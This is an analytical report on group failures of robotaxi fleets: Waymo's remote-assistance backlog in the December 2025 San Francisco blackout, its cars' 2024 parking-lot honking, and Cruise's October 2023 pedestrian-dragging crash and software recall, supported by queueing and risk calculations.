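Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppage events, which are stops of at least two minutes that companies must report to the CPUC. That averages nearly two per car, but Waymo has not published how they were spread across the fleet. More than 96% ended when the car drove on under its own software, presumably often after getting an answer from remote assistance. In the remaining cases, someone came to move the car, which was sometimes parked out of the way of traffic.

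If more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, people had to move cars in at most 63 cases. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 in its summary of the March hearing, so the number was probably exactly 63. SFCTA also wrote in the summary that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo cautioned that not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, and that some may have had other causes, such as erratic human drivers, heavy traffic or an ordinary wait behind a stationary vehicle. It added that nobody can be sure a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. Both points are reasonable, so the count probably overstates the effect of the dark signals.

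The two-minute threshold, by contrast, makes the count understate the disruption. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), a drivers' group that wants a limit on the number of robotaxis, objected in its own filing that much shorter stalls can cause long backups when the lights are out. It also pointed out that Waymo had left out the number of confirmation requests, the response times, the number of cars stuck at junctions and the length of the stops. At a minimum of two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours of stationary cars, but without their lengths the real total is unknown and could be several times that.

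*Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout, reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which is the company's most favourable figure. Even if all 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop, so the typical crossing went fairly well. But a single stationary car can block a junction for everyone behind it, so streets all over the area could still have been blocked.

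### A precaution that needed a person each time

Waymo's software already had the correct rule for a dark signal, which is to treat it as a four-way stop. An additional step caused the delay.

When a car reached a dark signal, its ADS sometimes sent a request to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The request went into a queue for a shared pool of staff, whom Waymo calls agents, and the system matched it with a free agent trained and certified for that type of request. The car stayed where it was until the agent had looked at the situation and sent an answer. The ADS then checked the answer against its own view of the road, and the car moved off.

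On an ordinary day the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to a Waymo letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. Waymo wrote that the ADS may contact remote assistance (RA) as an extra layer of safety even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. According to the CPUC filing, however, cars at dark signals "wait until their requests are addressed by RA agents." Requests at dark signals were therefore apparently among the exceptions, in which the software did not proceed by itself.

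Waymo introduced these checks in its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and found that they worked in smaller outages. When a few dozen cars are on the road, an extra check takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash, but several hundred cars needing checks in a blackout require a lot of human attention in a short time. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post about the blackout, calls this saturation, the engineering term for a system receiving more work than it can handle. Saturation is easy to overlook because it only occurs under heavy load. The post also notes that a company can quickly order more computing power from a cloud provider but can't add trained people as quickly.

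According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with remote assistance can drive on to a suitable place and pull over. But a car waiting in the queue for remote assistance is still connected, so this fallback would not normally apply to it. Cruise's cars may have had the same problem in North Beach, where the phone network was slow.

The reason the trouble grew at about 5 p.m. is less clear. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that the outage lasted into the evening and that the cars encountered more and more dark signals. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m. in late December and a crowded junction is harder to judge without street lights. This is only an inference from the timing, and Waymo has not given darkness as a cause.

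### The people on duty

Waymo has not published how many agents were working on 20 December. The closest figure is from February 2026, when about 70 were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. At the time of the blackout, the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Insurance Journal.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. If one site fails, the system sends its work to the others, but this doesn't help when all the sites are busy. Agents may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, and a special team in the United States handles the more complex emergencies. Waymo hasn't said how many of the 70 agents could confirm a dark signal.

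Waymo says in its letter that it plans staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, and that the number of requests per mile has fallen over time. Such forecasts cover usual demand but not the peaks that occur when many cars need help for the same reason. A company that halved its average number of requests and cut its staff to match could be less prepared for a blackout than before. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, wrote in its own letter to Markey that it guards against this by monitoring how busy its remote staff are and reducing the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

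Waymo also had too few people to answer its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA reports a similar problem six months earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, as Rivers reported in November 2026. With 70 agents, that would be one for every 64 cars, but Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure. At the March hearing, it declined to tell supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars, and that no federal standards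 govern this work.

### How the backlog grows

The basic rule of such a queue is simple. If s agents each need m minutes for a request, together they can answer s/m requests per minute. Let a be the number of new requests per minute. While a is below s/m, most cars get an answer quickly. When a is higher, the backlog grows every minute by

a − s/m

and it keeps growing, without limit, for as long as requests arrive at that rate.

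This example uses the 70 agents reported in February 2026, not the staffing on the night of the blackout, and all the other numbers are invented. Suppose that half of the agents are busy with the rest of the fleet, leaving 35 for San Francisco. The area without power has 400 cars, and each sends a request every 20 minutes of driving on average, which makes 20 requests per minute. Each request takes an agent three minutes because the junctions are crowded and hard to judge. The 35 agents can answer about 11.7 requests per minute, so the backlog grows by about 8.3 requests per minute.

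At that rate, 500 requests would be waiting after an hour, which is more than the number of cars. The basic rule overestimates the queue here because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send further requests. As more cars wait, fewer are driving, and new requests arrive more slowly until the agents can keep up. In the example, the queue levels off with about 132 cars waiting, 35 getting help from an agent and 233 driving. Each new request then waits about 11 minutes.

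The result depends heavily on how long an agent needs, as the table shows for the same 400 cars and 35 agents.

| Minutes per request | Requests answered per minute, at most | Cars waiting for an agent | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | almost none | a few seconds at most |
| 2 | 17.5 | 15 | about 1 minute |
| 3 | 11.7 | 132 | about 11 minutes |
| 4 | 8.8 | 190 | about 22 minutes |

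(These are averages for a queue that has settled down. Requests also bunch together by chance, which lengthens the waits somewhat when the agents are nearly fully occupied.)

When the average time agents spend on a request rises from two minutes to three, the number of waiting cars rises almost ninefold. A fleet can therefore cope for hours as an outage gradually makes the agents' work harder, then get stuck within half an hour without any sudden change in street conditions. Waymo's timeline roughly fits this pattern.

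The waiting cars also lengthen the queue. They block lanes and crowd junctions, which leads other cars to send requests they would not otherwise have sent. At three minutes per request, if each car in the example needed help after 10 minutes of driving instead of 20, about 250 of the 400 would be waiting, for some 21 minutes each. This feedback is specific to robotaxis, since customers on hold with a bank, for example, do not cause other customers to call.

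The published counts suggest that the number of dark signals alone was not enough to overwhelm a pool of 70 agents. If all 7,000 crossings had each prompted a one-minute request, the agents would have needed about 117 working hours, which 70 people can complete in less than two hours. About three and a half hours passed between the substation alarm and the suspension. Something else must therefore have made the agents fall behind. Many requests may have come within a short time, taken much longer than a minute, or come repeatedly from the same cars. Perhaps only a fraction of the agents held the right certificate, or far fewer than 70 were on duty. Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests and the response times.

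### Other explanations for the stoppages

Before Waymo gave its own explanation, several specialists suspected the mobile network. The blackout had affected mobile service as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the size of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. But neither Waymo's blog post the next day nor the account in the CPUC filing mentions connectivity.

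A complete loss of the network is unlikely to be the main cause. Waymo reported a surge in requests, which have to travel over the network to be counted, and nearly all of the stopped cars eventually drove on. The delay until 5 p.m. does not rule out a network problem, because many phone masts have backup batteries that can keep mobile service running for some hours after the power fails. A partial failure fits the evidence better. A slow connection would delay the pictures that an agent needs and so add to the minutes per request, and the table shows how much difference a single minute can make. Waymo's first explanation and its later one could therefore both be right.

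Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Cruise's outages, offers another possible explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen companies in the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. The order of answers matters because the cars can block each other. If five robotaxis in a line have all sent requests, answering the first may free the whole line, while answering the fifth achieves nothing until the four in front have moved. A system that treats each car separately can keep agents busy with cars that cannot go anywhere. SFCTA lists a new triage system among the changes that Waymo described in March. This is some evidence that the old system sorted poorly, though the new one may be for phone calls and other operational problems as much as for requests from cars.

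Smith also raises the possibility that agents answered promptly but the cars rejected their advice. The ADS can do that by design. But nobody has produced evidence that it happened on a large scale, and Waymo mentions only late answers in its account.

There is much better evidence that cars blocked other cars. Smith noticed this in pictures from that night. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, told Fortune that five Waymos crowded the junction outside his apartment. In the city's records, a quarter of the 42 incidents involve more than one driverless car. A photograph in the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance filing shows at least ten Waymos in a line near Broadway and Powell Street, where there is a stop sign but no traffic light. The taxi driver who wrote the filing suspects that the first car refused to enter a congested junction. He is a critic of the company and may be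 wrong about this line, but dark signals alone don't explain it. Waymo's own caveat about other causes supports this.

Most likely, several problems combined: confirmation requests delayed some cars, those cars blocked others, and the crowded junctions and perhaps a poor connection made every request slower to resolve. Only Waymo's records could show how much each problem contributed.

### Koopman's verdict and the late suspension

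Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. He told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

The first part of this verdict is fairly well supported, since the cars recognised most of the dark signals and crossed them. But operations and software are not clearly separate here. Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for a person, and it later dealt with the problem largely by changing the cars' behaviour. With the same software, it would have needed many more agents or far fewer cars. In the example, 53 agents instead of 35 would have been enough to prevent a lasting queue.

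Taking cars off the road before the queue formed would have shortened it by nearly as many cars as were removed. If Waymo had removed 100 of the 400 hypothetical cars, about 32 would have been waiting instead of 132. This is a strong argument for suspending service early, and it supports Koopman's second point. A suspension after the queue has formed takes longer to help, because the cars have to get through the same dark junctions to leave.

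Waymo has attributed the delay to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return and to its own protocol of taking riders to their destinations instead of cancelling trips in progress. That protocol explains why Waymo did not stop cars with passengers in them, but the company could have refused new bookings while it completed those trips. Waymo apparently also had no automatic alert for a surge in requests about dark signals, since it described such an alert as new in January.

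Pressure from the city may also have contributed to the suspension. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company complied with his request to clear the streets. The published accounts do not give the time of the call, so it is unclear whether it came before the suspension.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that the blackout was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. She wants the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Such staff would be expensive because they would be idle on most days, and they would need regular training to remain certified. At the March hearing, supervisors also discussed whether Waymo could bring in workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help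 stalled cars in person. Either measure would shorten the queue for help, but Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests, which is cheaper.

### Waymo's changes and the evidence since

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also tell the cars in a region that there is a blackout, and they then send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Jain went further, saying that cars at dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also reported more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

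In principle this should work well. Halving the number of requests in the example would remove the lasting queue without adding agents, and Jain described nearly eliminating one type of request. That would also free agents to help cars with other problems.

The change removes a safeguard. In a marked region, cars now cross junctions without human confirmation, although the junctions are unlit, crowded and full of impatient drivers. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance cites social media reports that some Waymos drove through dark junctions on 20 December without stopping. Nobody has verified these reports, and Waymo maintains that its cars handled the vast majority of situations successfully. The company has not published data on how often agents told a car at a dark signal to wait. If agents rarely did so, the check was mostly a formality and removing it adds little risk. The more often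 they did, the more the new setting raises the risk of a crash in return for fewer blocked streets.

The new setting also helps only if someone at Waymo, or an automatic system, marks the right area soon enough. Marking it at 5 p.m. on 20 December would have been too late for the first stuck cars, though it might have prevented most of the evening's queue.

No comparable power cut in San Francisco seems to have tested these changes in public since then. Outages and stoppages continued in the days after 20 December, according to SFMTA, but the changes were not yet complete. Later group stoppages had different causes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks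 traffic*. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that cars without charge blocked the streets. The traffic lights were not the problem that night, so a setting for blackouts would not have helped.

Waymo's suspension of service during a storm on 18 November 2026 offers some evidence on timing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said that it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Koopman had called for suspending service as soon as cars started having problems, and reducing the fleet in advance is an earlier step. It looks like an improvement on December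 2025, but Waymo had time to prepare because the storm was forecast, and it would not have that warning before a substation fire or an earthquake.

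## Identical cars reacting to one another: the honking of August 2024

In August 2024, Waymo's cars honked at one another night after night in a San Francisco parking lot and kept the neighbours awake. This episode shows the effect of cars reacting to each other almost in isolation, with no reported role for a power cut, lost connection or staff shortage. In the larger 2025 blackout, sixteen months later, Waymo's cars also blocked one another, but they had other problems too, so it is hard to say how much of the jam came from their reactions to each other.

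### The lot on Second Street

Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone on 25 June 2024 (DeMattia, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Keep Waking Up Neighbors With 4 AM Honking Spree*). A month later it rented a lot at 350 Second Street, next to apartment buildings in the South of Market district, where cars could wait between rides. It took over part of the lot on 28 July and the rest soon after, according to The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*.

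Most of the detail comes from Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived on the 13th floor next door and began livestreaming the lot in early August. On most evenings the cars started coming back between 7 and 9 p.m. The lot usually filled at about 4 a.m., and the noise then lasted up to an hour. DeMattia reports a second, lesser-known peak around rush hour. A neighbour's video shows more than two dozen cars in the lot, according to CBS News.

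SFist quotes another resident, Christopher Cherry, who described "a couple of honks here and there" that got worse as more cars arrived. At worst, the cars in the lot honked about every four seconds, according to a neighbour in a New York Times story excerpted in World Culture Pictorial's *Endless Honking of Waymo’s Driverless Taxis Wakes a Neighborhood*. The episode lasted about two and a half weeks, according to The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024).

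### The rule, with two cars and with ten

Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) describes the feature working as intended at a red light, where a Waymo honked at a garbage truck that was backing towards it. The horn was meant for people. *Sounds of the self-driving car* (Waymo, 2016), an early blog post about teaching the software to honk, explains that human drivers are not always aware of their surroundings and that a honk can alert them.

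If car A backs into a bay next to car B, which is already parked, B honks when the gap between them falls below its limit. A human driver in A would probably brake and look around. But A has no driver, and its sensors cover all sides, so its software has presumably already plotted a path that misses B and doesn't need the warning. Waymo has not explained how its software treats the sound of a horn. A carries on, B may honk again, and the noise ends after a honk or two, when A is in its bay.

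The honking spreads if B also reverses, because this triggers the rule in the car behind it. According to the New York Times story, the cars honked when they came near other vehicles and then changed direction. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes the same behaviour in a queue, where each car honked and then backed up.

If ten cars are in a line and the first reverses, each car behind it honks and reverses in turn, producing nine honks. The chain ends at the tenth car, but the cars still have to get into the lot, so they drive forward again, and the next one to reverse can start a new chain. Inside the lot, a single car can also set off several others directly. Digital Trends reports that when a Waymo reversed into a space, the parked Waymos nearby would start honking.

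In each of these steps, a car moving backwards triggers the honking. The cars were not responding to each other's horns, although it sounded that way from the 13th floor.

As far as the published accounts show, no car malfunctioned. Each one followed a sensible rule, and the fault appeared only when many cars with the same rule shared a small space. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 794* instead calls the episode a "glitch", and its automatic classification files it under lack of capability or robustness. That label is defensible, because a rule that makes a car honk at anyone backing into the next bay is a poor one for any parking lot. A single Waymo outside a supermarket would presumably honk needlessly too, but the honking would not multiply, because the drivers around it would not all follow the same rule.

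### Why the noise grew faster than the number of cars

Every honk in the lot needed two cars, so the number of possible honks depends on the number of pairs. Each of n cars can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying these counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten cars form 45 pairs and 30 cars form 435. Three times as many cars make nearly ten times as many pairs.

In a real lot, only neighbouring pairs matter, because a car at one end will not honk at a car reversing at the other. If each car has four neighbours within range, n cars form 2n such pairs, which is 20 for ten cars and 60 for thirty. The honking would then grow in proportion to the number of cars.

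That calculation assumes that the cars are always equally tightly packed, but a lot has a fixed size, so each new arrival has more neighbours than the last. In a hypothetical lot with 40 bays, suppose every arriving car reverses past four bays and sets off one honk for each occupied one. When the k-th car arrives, k − 1 bays are taken, so it sets off 4(k − 1)/40 honks on average. Over n arrivals, the average total is n(n − 1)/20 honks, or one-tenth of the number of pairs of cars.

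| Cars in the lot | All pairs | Neighbouring pairs, four neighbours each | Expected honks as the 40-bay lot fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 40 | 19 |
| 30 | 435 | 60 | 43.5 |

Even if cars react only to their neighbours, the noise therefore still grows faster than the number of cars, though at a lower level, until the lot is full. This fits Cherry's description. After that the company has to rent another lot, and the total noise grows only in proportion to the number of lots. Estimating noise from the number of pairs of cars therefore works well when more cars crowd into one place, but poorly when the whole fleet grows and spreads out.

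The invented lot also produces far too few honks. A honk every four seconds for an hour would be 900 honks, and the table has 43.5 for thirty cars. Both of the neighbours' figures describe the worst moments, so 900 is probably too high for a normal night, but even a tenth of it would be about twice the number in the table. Crowding alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, so the cars must also have reversed several times to get into their bays, honked repeatedly at the same neighbouring car, or set off chains like the one in the queue.

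### The first fix, the cul-de-sac and the second fix

Waymo announced a software update on 13 August. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *Waymo released a software update to solve its San Francisco “honkfest”*, the company said the feature had worked well in the city but that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots". The words "so often" suggest that Waymo expected some honking there but underestimated how much.

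The update stopped the honking in the lot but not elsewhere. Tung said that on the first night, several cars missed the entrance and drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, where they got backed up and honked. Waymo quickly barred its cars from the cul-de-sac and held an ice cream social for the neighbours. A couple of quiet days followed.

Then, early one morning on the weekend of 17 and 18 August, so many cars returned at once that a queue formed in the street. One of them reversed towards the cars behind it, and the chain of honking and backing up began. TechCrunch's *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)* puts this on Saturday and The Verge on Sunday. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that Tung observed a similar pattern, with the honking escalating when cars bunched up in the lot or when the queue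 reached the street.

Waymo has not published what the update changed. The Verge's account suggests that it applied only inside the lot, since cars on the road seemed unrestricted. If so, Waymo tied the fix to the lot, even though the honking could start wherever several Waymos were close together and one was reversing, including in a queue at the gate.

By Monday 19 August Waymo had issued a second update. That day Vishay Nihalani, its director of product and operations, appeared on Tung's livestream to apologise. He explained that Waymo wanted to reduce collisions even when its cars were not at fault. The feature made sense on public roads, he said, but had "an unintended effect" in parking lots (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*). Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reported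 that all the cars had the new software by then. Tung had heard no honking on Sunday night. One quiet night was weak evidence after the first fix, but the problem had been absent for more than three weeks by the time of The Star's article.

Pena also reports that Waymo would like its cars to identify other Waymos, which implies that they could not do so for this purpose at the time. This would address the cause more directly than a list of places where the horn is off, because a warning meant for a human driver is useless to a car without one. It would need an exception for Waymos driven manually by staff, who might well need the warning.

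### What a test of one car would have missed

According to the 2016 blog post, Waymo first tested its horn software by playing the honks only inside the car, so as not to confuse anyone on the road. Test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate, and engineers used the notes to refine the software. The company also hoped that its cars would one day predict how other drivers respond to a honk.

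This is a reasonable way to judge one honk from one car. The new feature would probably have passed on a city street, where a truck backs up, the Waymo honks, the truck driver stops, and nobody gets hurt. Waymo has not disclosed how it tested the 2024 feature, so it may have done much more than this. But more miles of the same kind would not have helped much. If 1% of the vehicles in a city are Waymos and they mix evenly with the rest, one in a hundred of a Waymo's encounters is with another Waymo. The chance that its nine nearest neighbours are all Waymos, as happened every night in the lot, is 0.01⁹, or one in a billion billion.

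A simulation can also miss the problem if all the other simulated cars behave like human drivers, because they brake when they hear a horn and the chain of honking never starts. To find it, engineers have to run the same driving software in every simulated car, which takes more computing power. They also need more than two cars, because two would produce only a honk or two, which would not alarm anyone.

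Simulations also need to measure more than collisions. The reports of the honking in the lot mention no crashes, so the worst night on Second Street might have counted as a success in a simulation that scored only collisions. Counting honks, or the minutes each car took to park, would have exposed the problem.

Even a test with thirty copies of the car inside the lot could have missed the problem with the first update, which apparently worked there. To find it, the engineers would have had to include the street outside and a burst of cars arriving together. A tester with one car mainly has to vary its surroundings, but in a fleet those surroundings include other cars, whose behavior also changes when the software does.

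### The dead-end street of 2021 and other gatherings

When identical cars behave oddly in a group, they may be reacting to one another or each following the same rule or route. One test is whether a car would have done the same thing alone. If it would have, the cause is the shared rule or route, and the other cars only add to the number doing it.

In the autumn of 2021, Waymo's test cars kept driving up 15th Avenue in San Francisco's Richmond District, turning round at the dead end and leaving again. They still had human drivers aboard. A resident told CBS News, for *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, that up to 50 came on some days, "literally every five minutes", and another said that it had gone on for six to eight weeks or more. (Fifty cars at that pace would take about four hours, so the cars can't have kept it up all day.)

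The Waymos were turning around because the city had closed nearby Lake Street to through traffic under its Slow Streets programme. Any vehicle that drove north on that block had to make a U-turn to get out, as Crowe (2021) explains in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*. According to a Waymo spokesperson in VICE's *waymo self driving vehicles keep going down the same dead end*, so many of the cars were there because the company had picked the street as one it wanted to drive on and learn from, and it had been expanding its testing across the city.

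The 2021 U-turns therefore came from cars choosing the same route. A single Waymo on that route would have made the same U-turn on an empty street. Doubling the number of cars would only double the number of U-turns, without the faster growth that occurs when pairs of cars react to each other. A television crew filmed two Waymos trying to turn at the same time, so the cars may have interacted slightly, but that interaction did not bring them to the street.

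The same pattern returned in Atlanta in May 2026, when a resident counted about 50 Waymos on one dead-end street between 6 and 7 a.m., according to WSB-TV. Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood* attributes it to an apparent routing problem. On San Francisco's Brannan Street, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van because a double solid line kept them from passing, according to *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026). They too were mostly following a shared rule, since a single Waymo would also have stayed behind the van.

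A clearer case of interaction came on 6 December 2025, when two Waymos touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. They stopped in the middle of the road and blocked a third Waymo coming downhill. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that a fourth was stuck behind the third. Neither of the first two cars had a passenger. A man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with them.

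Neither car would have hit anything without the other, so the contact resulted from their interaction. Whether it mattered that the cars were identical is less certain, because two human drivers can also bump into each other while turning in a narrow street. Shared software could have made the contact more likely, because two cars that follow the same rule about when to wait and when to go may both wait and then both go, whereas two people would usually wait for different lengths of time. Waymo said only that it was looking into the contact.

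## One fault in every car: the Cruise crash of October 2023 and its recall

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another driver had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. No other robotaxi was involved, but five weeks later Cruise recalled all 950 copies of its driverless software because every copy had the fault that made this car move after the collision.

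Most of the detail in this section comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise filed both with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and Exponent used data that Cruise supplied. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school research centre, notes that the appendix is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The speeds and times below come from the car's recordings and are probably accurate. The explanation of how the software chose its response is harder to check because Cruise redacted much of it.

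### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across Market Street. A woman was crossing 5th Street on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. The Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

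| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 1.17 before | She comes off the Nissan |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It comes to a first stop |
| 1.83 after | It starts to move again, reaching 7.7 mph |
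| 5.8 after | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to its final stop |

Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting the pedestrian, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

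It is less clear whether a computer could have done better. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths showed that they might collide. However, it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's own path, and did not plan for one hitting the other. If the car had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have met Exponent's deadline by about two seconds. Exponent concluded that even then the second collision "may not have been avoidable". The redacted pages may explain why. Cruise went further, writing in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Braking between 0.78 and 0.25 seconds before the impact could have made it less severe, but Exponent did not work out by how much.

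### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem, a part of its software, determined what the car did after an impact. It could make the car stop where it was or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over in many cases, to reduce danger and disruption. A careful human driver would also pull over after scraping a door, because a car stopped in a lane at night can cause a second crash.

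The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck, and how severe the collision seemed. The subsystem determined the place of impact from the object's last tracked position. The tracking relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in the lidar's view, and it was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore put her beside the car when she was in front of it.

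The subsystem classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car carried out an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get it to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

The software also no longer classified the object as a person, but this made no difference to the response because the subsystem treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a pedestrian. Better recognition of people would therefore not have kept the car still unless the software also had her correct position.

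Exponent calls the mistake about the side impact the root cause and a map error a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to go any further. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the impact.

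The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, so no remote adviser could have stepped in. Cruise told the DMV two weeks later that the car had moved again on its own, and that staff gave input only after the final stop.

The car stopped the second time because its software mistook a wheel mismatch for a malfunction, not because it had detected a person. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not track them. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

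Exponent's comparison with human drivers therefore suggests that a person would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert person would have noticed the impact and not driven on without looking.

### A latent shared defect

Cruise's fault was a latent shared defect: every copy of the software had it, but it was harmless until one car met the conditions that triggered it. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that all 950 units had the defect. The filing lists production dates from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023, so some cars may have carried the fault for nearly two years before anyone knew of it.

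Exponent found no failure of a sensor, computer or other hardware in the car that could have contributed to the crash. Mechanics had recalibrated one of its cameras that morning, and tests had confirmed that the problem was solved. The fault was a mistake in the design that Cruise's other cars shared, so a recall made sense. None of the investigations suggested that the mistake was deliberate.

Every copy would have done the same in a situation that matched this one in detail, including the woman's position, the angle of her leg, the lidar's view and the faulty stretch of map. If she had landed differently, the same car might have stayed put. The cars shared the rule that turned sensor data into a response, but their sensor data differed because each was on its own street with its own surroundings.

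This is why the defect did not make the cars fail together. The server outage of June 2022 stopped nearly 60 cars, while the crash at Fifth and Market involved only one. The other cars were no more likely to drag someone that evening than the day before, but engineers had learned from the crash how all of them would respond in the same situation.

A latent shared defect can still make many cars fail at once if they encounter its trigger at the same time, as happened with Waymo's confirmation requests in the December 2025 blackout. Cruise's defect could be triggered only when a person was lying low on the ground in front of a moving car, and no ordinary event creates that situation across a city.

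### One crash in 10 to 100 million miles

After the crash, Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the fault could cause harm again. On 26 October it concluded that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

If R is the average number of miles between such collisions, a fleet that drives M miles should expect M/R of them. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is

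1 − e^(−M/R)

The table applies Cruise's range to four distances. The first and last are based on a robotaxi driving 50,000 miles a year, an invented round figure.

| Miles driven with the defect | Expected collisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one car in a year) | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| 5 million (roughly Cruise's total up to the crash) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 5% to 39% |
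| 34.4 million (what Waymo drove in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2024) | 0.34 to 3.4 | 29% to 97% |
| 1 billion (20,000 cars in a year) | 10 to 100 | practically certain |

A single car would cause one such collision in 200 to 2,000 years of driving, so testing one car could not be expected to reveal the defect. A fleet of the size Waymo plans would cause one every four to 37 days. Even then, the collisions would almost never coincide, because at the highest rate in the table, 100 a year, the chance of a second within an hour of the first is about 1%.

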